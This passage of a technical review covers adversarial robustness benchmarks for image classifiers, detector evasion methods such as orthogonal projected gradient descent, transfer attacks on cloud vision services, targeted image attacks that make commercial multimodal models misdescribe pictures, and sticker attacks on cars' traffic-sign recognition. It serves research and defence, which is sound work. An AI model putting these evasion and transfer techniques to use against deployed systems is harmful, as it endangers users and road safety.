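A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record network misclassified. They rated their confidence in each answer as high or low, and later classified the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, also classified the attacked images.

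Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get the other 7,371 attacked images right. On that assumption, average human accuracy was 90.46% over the whole test set, and GPT-4's was 85.31%. The human figure means that people correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images.

This is the source of the claim that roughly 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels, but an average error of 9.5% doesn't mean that 9.5% of the images were invalid. People did about 25 percentage points better on the clean versions, so they still got roughly 11% of those wrong, which would account for about 3 of the 9.5 points. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants, or one confident participant, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the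 same wrong answer. One picture labelled "horse", for example, no longer looked like a horse to people after the attack.

Fort illustrated his objection to the 8/255 budget with two pictures, and this study gives it better evidence. But the study is small, and its judges were members of the team. The close match between average human accuracy and the predicted ceiling may also be partly a coincidence, because human accuracy depends on which network the attack targeted. Earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks produce more images that fool people.

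Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving invalid images out of the benchmark. Doing so raises their own network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273) and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. But their network had misclassified all 727 of the removed images, so removing them could only raise its score. Another network might have classified some of them correctly, and an attack on it might make different images invalid. For a fair comparison, people would need to check each network's attacked images separately.

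### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and a robustness score alone does not show by how much. *VanillaBench* compares all 186 robust networks in four RobustBench rankings with undefended networks. The table gives the average loss in percentage points against four references. The "similar network" column includes exact matches, and the last column uses only exact matches.

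| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Best undefended | Median undefended | Similar network | Same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The right reference for measuring a robust classifier's accuracy loss depends on the question. A company choosing between a robust classifier and the best available one would want to compare those two. A researcher studying the effect of adversarial training should compare a network trained that way with the same network trained normally. On ImageNet, the accuracy loss nearly doubles when the reference changes from the median undefended network to the best, because undefended networks there range from 38.1% to 91.0% accuracy.

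Of the 184 networks with an architecture-matched reference, 94 are compared with a similar network because no exact match is available. The WideResNet-70-16 with 70.69% robust accuracy has a clean accuracy of 93.25%. This is 6.3 points below the best undefended classifier (99.5%), but only 2.1 points below its assigned substitute, a smaller WideResNet (95.34%). An undefended WideResNet-70-16 trained on the same 50 million generated images might do better than the substitute, in which case adversarial training would reduce clean accuracy by more than 2.1 points.

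The loss of clean accuracy also varies between defences. Two RobustBench entries that combine an ordinary network with a robust one reach about 95.2% clean accuracy, with robust accuracies of 68.06% and 69.71%. A small network with mathematically proven robustness has a clean accuracy of 44.73% and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%.

### Faults in the test images

Three known problems with CIFAR-10's test set differ in how much they could affect a ranking.

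In *Do We Train on Test Data?*, Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler (2019) found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images, or about 330, have near-duplicates in the training set. A network can memorise these images instead of learning to recognise what they show. If it withstands attacks on 95% of the near-duplicates and 70% of the other test images, its score is 70.8%, which is 0.8 points too high. The ranking changes only if some networks benefit more than others. This could happen because large networks can memorise more, and image generators may reproduce their training images. But even a large difference in memorisation could not explain a gain of 30 points.

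Wrong labels affect fewer images. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) confirmed 54 errors in CIFAR-10's test set by having people check labels that software had flagged. Correcting them could move a score by at most 0.54 points. The networks at 71.59% and 71.07% are 52 images apart, so their order could reverse only if they disagreed on nearly all of the mislabelled images. For entries a few hundredths of a point apart, disagreement on a few of those images could be enough.

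Accuracy drops more on new images. Recht and colleagues (2018) followed the original collection procedure to make CIFAR-10.1, a new test set of about 2,000 images, and found that clean accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of networks. This casts doubt on the absolute scores more than on the ranking. When Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.1, networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher robust accuracy on the new images too. But with only 2,000 images, a score near 70% has a sampling error of about two points either way, so CIFAR-10.1 can confirm the broad order but can't reliably rank networks with similar scores.

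Sampling error also affects close comparisons on the original test set. The networks scoring 71.07% and 70.69% are 38 images apart. If exactly one of them is right on 1,000 images, chance alone could produce a difference of about 62 images. Researchers often report leads of this size. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a score of 50.45% for a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, and claims a lead of 0.46 points over the strongest published method of its kind. Its margin of ±0.20 covers the variation between four training runs but not the uncertainty from the choice of test images.

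### Is a fixed budget enough for comparing methods?

No real attacker has to keep every colour value within 8/255 of the original. The benchmark's defenders can reply that an artificial rule still allows a fair comparison if everyone follows it. Croce and colleagues themselves say that a good score does not guarantee safety in deployment.

The leaderboard's history supports this reply when the differences are large. Because the images, the budget and the basic attack stayed the same, researchers could see that additional training images helped far more than most new defences. A shared collection of trained networks is also useful for testing attacks outside the original budget. For example, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) uses nine RobustBench networks to compare attacks that change only a few pixels. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, its new attack broke 455 images that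 an established attack missed, and missed 263 that the established attack broke.

The reply is weaker when methods are designed for different goals. MMA training is meant to give each image as much protection as that image allows, instead of protecting all images up to one limit. It scores 41.44% at 8/255, below the network of Mądry and colleagues, but that score alone doesn't show whether it achieved this goal. The choice of limit can also matter a great deal, as with the MNIST networks that lost almost all their robustness just above the limit used in training. Testing at several limits would reveal such drops, but it would take more computing and make the ranking less simple.

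An average over ten classes can also hide large differences between them. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy under the L∞ norm was especially poor for deer. They also found that most robust networks were underconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, against 4 for an ordinary network, and one network had a gap of 70. Rescaling the confidences removed much of the gap but not all. Underconfidence would matter in a system that sends uncertain cases to a person, because the classifier would send too many.

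Invalid images could eventually make the ranking misleading, because a network could raise its score by being insensitive to changes that people notice, as some defended MNIST networks are. A network at 73.71% can still improve a lot on valid images, but one that scored well above 90% at this budget would probably be keeping the original label on some images that people would label differently.

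## Do small-image results hold for larger images and other changes?

Researchers usually attack defended ImageNet networks with an L∞ limit of 4/255, half the 8/255 they allow on CIFAR-10. The total change can still be larger, because a 224×224 colour ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture. Under an L∞ limit of ε, a change to n values has an L2 length of at most ε√n, reached when every value changes by ε. This maximum is about 1.7 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and (4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.1 for ImageNet at 4/255.

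L2 budgets are just as hard to compare. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides the L2 length of a change by √n, where n is the number of values in the image, to get a typical change per value. By this measure, the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 allows 0.009 per value, while the ImageNet budget of 2 used in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) allows only 0.005. But the ImageNet budget allows more if the attacker concentrates the change on a few values. It is enough to turn four values from 0 to 1, whereas the CIFAR-10 budget is too small to do this to even one value.

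Singh and colleagues also tested whether more pixels make a network easier to attack. They took a network trained on 224×224 images and tested it on larger versions of the test images, with ε fixed at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 56.1% at 224 pixels, 57.3% at 256 and 56.6% at 320, although the 320-pixel images have twice as many values as the 224-pixel ones. At 8/255, it rose slightly from 30.4% at 224 pixels before falling to 27.9% at 320. Over this modest range, size alone made little difference to robust accuracy at the usual budget of 4/255. This fits Tanay and Griffin's objection that the ordinary signal grows along with the attack.

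### Training methods that needed changes

Adversarial training also works on larger images. Dong and colleagues tested eight defences on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, and adversarially trained networks were the most robust on both. According to *VanillaBench*, RobustBench's 30 ImageNet networks average 73.12% clean accuracy and 46.69% robust accuracy at 4/255.

The best network designs are different, however. WideResNets lead on CIFAR-10, but Singh and colleagues used two newer designs on ImageNet. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the picture into patches and compares them with one another. A ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. The table shows robust accuracy at 4/255 for a small version of each as Singh and colleagues added changes one by one.

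| Training set-up | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, light augmentation, 50 passes through the data | 37.1% | 31.8% |
| Convolutional stem | 37.6% | 34.4% |
| Start from a network with ordinary training | 42.2% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 47.5% | 44.0% |
| 300 passes | 49.5% | 48.1% |

The stem is the first part of the network. In the original designs, it cuts the picture into separate blocks in one step, while a convolutional stem shrinks the picture through a few layers of overlapping filters. Augmentation means randomly altering the training pictures, for example by cropping them or blending two together.

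Heavy augmentation helped the ConvNeXt only because its training started from an ordinary network. The same training failed when it started from random weights. This may explain why earlier ImageNet researchers had advised against heavy augmentation, and why *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports good results without it. The paper's three transformers lost 8 to 9 percentage points of clean accuracy, about a tenth.

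Some findings from small datasets did not hold on larger ones. A study of transformers on CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet had concluded that longer training does not improve robustness, but Singh and colleagues gained 2 to 6 points from it on full ImageNet. Stronger training attacks helped less than one might expect, with a second attack step adding only 1.1 points. Researchers first found on ImageNet that robustness improves with smooth activation functions, which replace the sharp on-off switch in each unit with a gradual one. Others then confirmed the benefit on CIFAR-10.

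Whether adversarial training lowers clean accuracy also depends on the model's architecture. *RobustART* (2021) reports that mild adversarial training on ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 0.5/255, raised the clean accuracy of transformers and lowered that of convolutional networks.

### Billion-image training

Larger networks and more data have also improved robustness on larger images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a transformer with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. The images had captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record.

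To make this computationally feasible, Wang and colleagues did most of the training on images shrunk to 112×112 with a one-step attack, then trained briefly at full size with a three-step attack. They tested the method on a smaller transformer, using a 20-step PGD attack. Training on shrunken images alone gave 39.3% robust accuracy, and the short full-size stage raised it to 52.5%. Full-size training throughout gave 54.5% but took four times as much computation. Training on small images therefore produced most of the robustness with less computation, but the network still needed some training on large ones.

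*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54% with generated images. Generated images had previously brought only limited gains on ImageNet, unlike on CIFAR-10. RobustBench uses 5,000 images for ImageNet, so sampling error at this level is about 1.3 points either way, and the two results are practically tied.

These scores are close to the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%, but the ImageNet attacker can change each pixel value only half as much. When Singh and colleagues retrained their best network for the CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, its accuracy on attacked ImageNet images was only 33.2%.

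Part of the gain from generated images may also come from their coverage of a particular test set, so it may not carry over to other images. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) reports that the gains are largest for the test images that most resemble the generated ones, and that training on the 1% of generated images most similar to the test images can work about as well as training on all of them.

### Do rankings agree?

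Dong and colleagues' results mostly allow a comparison between kinds of defence, because JPEG compression is the only defence they tested on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Two patterns held on both datasets. Adversarial training led, and defences with random components did well against black-box attacks that rely on queries, since random answers spoil the attacker's estimate of the gradient. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one such defence kept 79.7% accuracy under a query attack and 23.5% under a white-box attack. On ImageNet, two randomised defences led most of the query tests, including random resizing and padding, which Athalye and colleagues had reduced to 0% with a white-box attack.

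The finding that did not hold for larger images is that two newer transfer attacks work no better than an older one. The newer methods were meant to transfer better, one by adding momentum to the search and the other by randomly resizing the image at each step. On CIFAR-10, they left the network of Mądry and colleagues with 70.4% and 70.0% accuracy, compared with 70.2% for the older method. On ImageNet, both lowered accuracy further than the older method did. Dong and colleagues suggest that an attack on a larger image can more easily overfit to the surrogate, and that the newer methods prevent this. But they used an adversarially trained surrogate on CIFAR-10 and an ordinary one on ImageNet, so image size may not fully explain the difference.

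Even on one dataset, the ranking of defenses can depend on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, TRADES beat the network of Mądry and colleagues at a budget of 0.05 but lost to it at 0.15.

### Are AutoAttack's changes easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) that the CIFAR-10 budget is unrealistically large because a simple detector can spot the attack. The detector uses a Fourier transform to describe each image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine checkerboards. A random forest (a vote among many decision trees) then learns how the strengths of these patterns differ between clean and attacked images.

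They attacked undefended WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet pictures shrunk to three sizes. The table gives the share of all attacks that both fooled the network and escaped the detector. The last column is calculated from their detection scores, assuming they tested equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Images | Undetected at 8/255 | Undetected at 4/255 | Undetected at 1/255 | Clean images rejected, 8/255 detector |
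|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 0% | 0.3% | 15% | 8% |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels | 11% | 27% | 49% | 34% |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 4% | 19% | 55% | 39% |
| ImageNet, 128 pixels | 0.7% | 17% | 47% | 33% |

At 8/255, detection does improve with resolution. But this detector also rejected at least a third of clean ImageNet pictures, which would make it useless in practice. A second version, which examines the network's internal values instead of the image, missed at most 0.3% of ImageNet attacks at 8/255 at any image size and rejected no more than about 3% of clean pictures. Resolution made little difference to its results.

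The attacker in this experiment also did not try to evade the detector. AutoAttack fooled an undefended network on 56% of CIFAR-10 images and nearly all ImageNet images with a change of only 1/255, so most of an 8/255 change was unnecessary. Two older attacks that look for the smallest successful change, DeepFool and the L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner, escaped the image-based detector 41% to 53% of the time at every image size. *Frequency Centric Defense Mechanisms against Adversarial Examples* (Shah, Khakhi and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for another Fourier detector, which was 99% accurate against FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 but 50% accurate against DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack on ImageNet.

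An attacker needs larger changes to fool an adversarially trained network, so detection might help more with such networks. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) leaves the combination of detection and adversarial training as an open question. *SpectralDefense* (2021), which introduced the detector, leaves open how well the detector would work against an adaptive attacker.

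In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) defeated four other detectors, three on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet. Earlier attackers had usually added the classifier's loss and the detector's score together, and often used all of the allowed change to the image to fool only one of the two. The new attack works on one at a time and removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other. For example, if the direction (3, 1) best fools the classifier and (1, 1) raises the detector's score fastest, subtracting the part of the first that lies along the second leaves (1, −1). A step in that direction still helps to fool the classifier and, to a first approximation, leaves the detector's score unchanged.

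All four protected classifiers fell to 0% accuracy, and their detectors did worse than random guessing. One detector's original paper had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded. With the same budget, the new attack succeeded every time, even with the detector set to reject 5% of clean images. The Fourier detector would take some extra work to attack because it uses a random forest, which has no gradient to follow, but BPDA was designed to get around that kind of obstacle.

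### Protection against other norms

Singh and colleagues trained their networks only against L∞ attacks and then tested them under two other norms. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so an L1 budget of 75 lets an attacker turn 75 of a picture's 150,528 values from 0 to 1.

| Network | L∞ budget 4/255 | L2 budget 2 | L1 budget 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an older convolutional network | 33.2% | 18.9% | 3.8% |
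| Small ConvNeXt | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| Small ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Large ConvNeXt, convolutional stem | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| Large ViT, convolutional stem | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

Training against L∞ attacks protects only partly against L2 and L1 attacks. L1 attacks do the most damage, probably because the network was never trained on large changes to a single value. The network's design matters more than L∞ scores alone would show. Changing the stem of the small ConvNeXt raised its L∞ score by about one point and its L2 and L1 scores by about ten, though Singh and colleagues could not explain why the stem helps so much. The large ViT trails the large ConvNeXt under L∞ but leads clearly under L2 and L1, so a leaderboard with only L∞ scores would rank them in the wrong order for an attacker who makes a few large changes.

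Scale also helped here. Wang and colleagues' billion-parameter network raised the best L2 and L1 scores among L∞-trained networks by 14.2 and 12.9 points, respectively.

### Blur, noise and weather

Cameras can produce blurred, noisy or foggy pictures without any attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich built CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C to test models on such images, with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) applied a similar set of 15 corruptions to images of digits, and adversarially trained models did badly on them.

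| Test digits | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Average over 15 corruptions | 91.2% | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Increased brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 98.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 52.1% |
| Isolated noisy pixels | 95.2% | 57.5% | 97.1% |
| Glass blur | 94.0% | 93.9% | 90.6% |
| Outlines only | 67.2% | 79.8% | 62.8% |

The adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors on the corrupted digits as the ordinary one. The two networks differ in design, so training may not explain the whole gap, but two other adversarially trained networks did about as badly. Mu and Gilmer blame the rounding trick that works on near-binary pixels, because brightening or fog can push much of the background over the threshold at once.

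But they say that adversarial training greatly improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, so the harm seems to be at least partly another peculiarity of MNIST.

They also tested whether training on some corruptions improves accuracy on others. Training on one corruption almost completely solved that corruption. But when they trained on 30 of their original 31 corruptions and tested on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%.

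*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports how often ImageNet-C's corruptions fooled large networks with ordinary training. For a large CLIP model trained on five billion captioned images, the rate rose from 6.4% at the mildest level of corruption to 39.3% at the most severe, with an average of 20.3%. A transformer trained only on ImageNet, by filling in hidden parts of pictures, averaged 56.9%. But another transformer averaged 21.3% with far less data than CLIP, about 13 million labelled pictures. That was slightly better than a CLIP model trained on a billion captioned images (21.7%).

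### New photographs

Data can also shift naturally, as when photographs come from another source or show objects in unfamiliar settings. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. More accurate models usually do better on new photographs too, and they allowed for this in the comparison. If models with 76% accuracy on the original test set typically score 64% on a new one, a model designed to be robust that gets the same two scores has gained nothing from that design.

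They found that, by this standard, robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often gave little or no robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left a large gap in accuracy. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a later study of 36 models, supports these findings. Its tests include ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and it reports that robustness across the tests grows with the logarithm of the amount of data and the size of the network. Each tenfold increase therefore brings a similar gain, so further progress requires much more data or much larger networks.

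These findings are consistent with the CIFAR-10.1 result, where robust networks kept roughly the same ranking on new photographs. That test also included an attack, which adversarial training had prepared the networks for.

### Fine-tuning robust networks

Some of the best evidence that robustness carries over comes from reusing robust ImageNet networks on other tasks. Singh and colleagues took networks trained to resist changes of 8/255 and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on three smaller datasets, including Flowers-102, which contains photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The table compares the networks' robust accuracy at 8/255 with that of XCiT, the transformer from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*.

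| Network | ImageNet | Flowers-102 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small XCiT | 25.0% | 47.9% | 32.2% | 56.1% |
| Small ConvNeXt | 29.6% | 50.9% | 32.3% | 56.0% |
| Large XCiT | 28.7% | Not tested | 35.1% | 57.6% |
| Large ConvNeXt | 33.2% | 54.8% | 34.2% | 58.2% |

The large ConvNeXt reaches 58.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, matching the best RobustBench entry trained only on CIFAR-10 images, and has a clean accuracy of 93.6%. Networks built for large photographs can therefore do well on tiny ones after some additional training.

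Their ranking carried over less well. ConvNeXt leads XCiT by about 4.5 points on ImageNet and by 3 on the flowers, which are also large photographs, but the two are nearly level on both CIFAR datasets. A comparison on CIFAR-10 alone would have given no reason to prefer either design for robustness. The results also don't show how much of the benefit comes from robust training and how much from the more than one million additional photographs. To separate the two, someone would have to fine-tune an ordinary ImageNet network in the same way.

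## Do laboratory attacks work on commercial vision systems?

Attackers usually don't know a commercial vision system's network, training images or full list of labels, but they can still try a transfer attack, built on a surrogate model of their own. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) credit Papernot and colleagues with showing that such attacks can work on models hosted online. Most of what researchers knew about why attacks transfer still came from laboratory models, so Mao and colleagues checked whether it held for Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition, and the cloud services of Alibaba and Baidu.

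### Four cloud services

The study had two tasks, naming the object in a photograph and labelling a face as male or female. For each task, Mao and colleagues took 200 photographs and attacked each one in 180 ways, producing 36,000 adversarial images. The attacks combined nine algorithms with surrogate models that differed in design, depth and training.

Mao and colleagues could not use MNIST or CIFAR-10 because the commercial services are designed for large photographs and use their own labels. For a handwritten zero, Amazon's service returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", each with over 96% confidence. These labels are reasonable, but none identifies the digit as zero, so a researcher could not tell whether an attack on the digit had changed anything. The team instead used ImageNet photographs at 512×512 pixels and faces at 384×384.

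Even with photographs, the services return several labels at once. For a picture of a baseball, Amazon's service gave "Sports" 91.7%, "Sphere" 86.7% and "Baseball" 78.9%. Counting only the top label would make this a mistake. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand the acceptable labels for each class on each service, and ignored labels below a confidence threshold (50% for Google and Amazon, 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which tend to report lower confidence). They then counted two kinds of success:

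- An image is misclassified if no acceptable label for the true class remains.
- An image is matched if the service returns the wrong class that the surrogate chose.

If the surrogate classifies an attacked image of a baseball as an orange, and the service returns "Sports" at 70% and "Orange" at 60%, the image counts as matched but not misclassified, because "Sports" is still acceptable. The table gives the average success rate across the settings that use ResNet, the main type of surrogate. An attacker who chose one of these settings at random would get roughly this rate.

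| Service | Object misclassified | Object matched | Woman labelled male | Man labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | Not offered | Not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

Most attacks failed, but a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send many images cheaply. The scoring affects the exact rates. Counting photographs that the service would have mislabelled anyway raises the attacks' success rate, while accepting broad labels such as "Sports" as correct lowers it. Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the companies.

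### Which laboratory conclusions held

| Conclusion from laboratory models | Result on the cloud services | Held? |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM transfers better than PGD, and PGD better than the Carlini and Wagner attack | Single-step attacks such as FGSM did best, and the Carlini and Wagner attack did badly | Yes |
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | They succeeded at a low but clearly positive rate | Partly |
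| A larger L∞ budget makes attacks transfer better | The L2 length of the change mattered much more | Partly |
| Simpler surrogates work better | A medium depth sometimes worked best | No |
| Surrogates of one design, VGG, work best | No design was best overall | No |
| A larger lead in raw score for the wrong class helps | Only a larger lead in probability helped | No |

The first and third rows may have the same explanation, which is that FGSM transfers well mainly because it changes the image more. Its changes have almost the greatest L2 length that an L∞ limit allows, while the Carlini and Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. Mao and colleagues found that ranking the attacks by L2 length gave roughly the same order as ranking them by misclassification, and the correlation between the two exceeded 0.8.

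To test this, they generated images without the gradient. They randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 patterns until one fooled the surrogate. The resulting images fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%, well above the averages in the first table. But a change of 0.1 is about 25 brightness steps out of 255, more than six times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255. Some of the images probably succeeded only because the services classify noisy photographs poorly.

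The finding on depth is less certain. A VGG surrogate with 16 layers misled the services about 8 percentage points more often than versions with 11, 13 or 19 layers. Mao and colleagues appear to have used only one pretrained network per depth, so the difference could come from that particular 16-layer network rather than its depth. They also measured complexity by depth, whereas the laboratory study they contradict measured it by how sharply a model's loss changes, so both findings could be right.

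The last row of the table involves a setting in the Carlini and Wagner attack that makes the wrong class lead by a chosen margin in raw score. A large margin need not mean anything, as with the network whose scores are multiplied by 1,000. For one surrogate, raising the margin from 60 to 200 did not make the attack more successful against Amazon's service.

Pretraining surrogates on ImageNet made them more accurate but not uniformly better for attacks. It lowered the attacks' misclassification rate by about 2 points and raised their matching rate by about 2 points. It is therefore hard to say what makes a surrogate "similar" to a commercial model, and attackers have to find a good one by trial and error.

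### Multimodal models in 2026

Newer tests involve multimodal models, which take pictures and text and answer in sentences. The attacker alters a picture so that the model describes it as if it were a different one. This is a targeted attack, a kind that laboratory researchers once thought almost never transfers from one model to another.

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a transferable attack on three OpenAI GPT-5.6 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Tested on 1,000 pairs of pictures per model, it succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that a slightly older method succeeded 69.2% of the time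 on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

Attacks on these models can stop working quickly. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), four older attacks never succeeded against six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The test's threshold was strict, a similarity of at least 0.9 to the target, but average similarity never exceeded 0.06, so no more than a fifth of the images could have passed even at a threshold of 0.3. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes the weak transfer of earlier methods to their use of only the surrogate's final layer, which makes the attack overfit to that surrogate.

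Newer models are not always harder to attack. Claude 4.7 was easier to fool than Claude 4.6 in the test above, but *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that smaller GPT-5 models were more robust than GPT-4.1 models when asked whether an attacked picture and caption matched.

The people who designed these attacks also ran the tests, and the success rates depend on how they scored the descriptions. Still, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the attacks working on the chatbots' own web pages, including a picture of a panda that three models described as a dog. These hand-picked examples can't give a success rate, but they show that the companies' processing of uploaded pictures doesn't always remove the attack. They don't show how the four cloud labelling services would do today, because those services are different products from the chatbots.

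### Attacks on defended models

A company could also defend its model, for example by adversarial training. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested how such defenses affect transfer attacks. They ran nine attacks with 18 surrogates against 163 other models, 78 for CIFAR-10 and 85 for ImageNet, at the usual L∞ budgets. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points. Its defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

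| Dataset and surrogate | Undefended targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended surrogate | 71.4 | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10, defended surrogate | 20.9 | 9.0 |
| ImageNet, undefended surrogate | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, defended surrogate | 8.2 | 4.2 |

Attacks work best when the surrogate and target are both defended or both undefended. Mądry and colleagues had found the same with copies of a single network, and here it holds on average across many designs and defences. The robustness of a defended surrogate made no clear difference to how well the attacks worked.

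Defences help against transfer attacks, but less than earlier benchmarks suggested, because those benchmarks used only undefended surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack with an undefended surrogate lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, while the best with a defended surrogate lowered it by 17.2. The defended models still classified 70.5% of the images correctly on average.

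Fenaux and colleagues also argue that a company may gain by not disclosing whether its model is defended, because the attacker then has to guess which surrogate to use. In their game, the company can choose at random between a defended and an undefended model. Against one attack on ImageNet, the best strategy is to use the undefended model about 22% of the time, but this lowers the expected error rate only from 36.4% to 36.1%. Across all 18 combinations of attack and dataset, secrecy helps by at most about one percentage point, and in seven it doesn't help at all. The argument is sound within the game, but few companies would run an undefended model for so small a benefit.

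### Traffic signs in four cars

Someone who alters a road sign has to print the change, and a moving camera records it from many distances. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stickers designed in the laboratory could hide signs from commercial cars.

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands popular in the United States. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, including one that does both. The researchers tested three published attacks on each of these five functions, building each attack separately on two surrogate models. This gave 30 combinations, and they drove past each sign three times.

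In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, the attack succeeded on all three drives. Both of these attacks targeted the stop-sign function of the car that recognises both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for transfer between laboratory models. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, although its original paper reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

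Two of the six attacks on that one stop-sign function had a 100% success rate, and the other four had 0%. With only three drives per test, an attack that works half the time would fail every time in one case out of eight, so some of the 28 may not be complete failures. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because none had public code. Their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the original surrogates, so faulty copies probably don't explain the failures.

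The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four.

### How sign memory affects an attack

Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory and behaved as if it were still there until they passed the spot. The fourth car, which recognises only stop signs, did not retain it.

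With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the car at every moment when it might detect the sign. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once. If the car has m chances to detect a sign, and the attack succeeds at the i-th with probability pᵢ independently of the others, then

chance of hiding the sign throughout = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m

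chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_m)

With ten chances and the same probability each time, the results are:

| Success at each moment | Real sign hidden throughout | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% | 97% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost certain |
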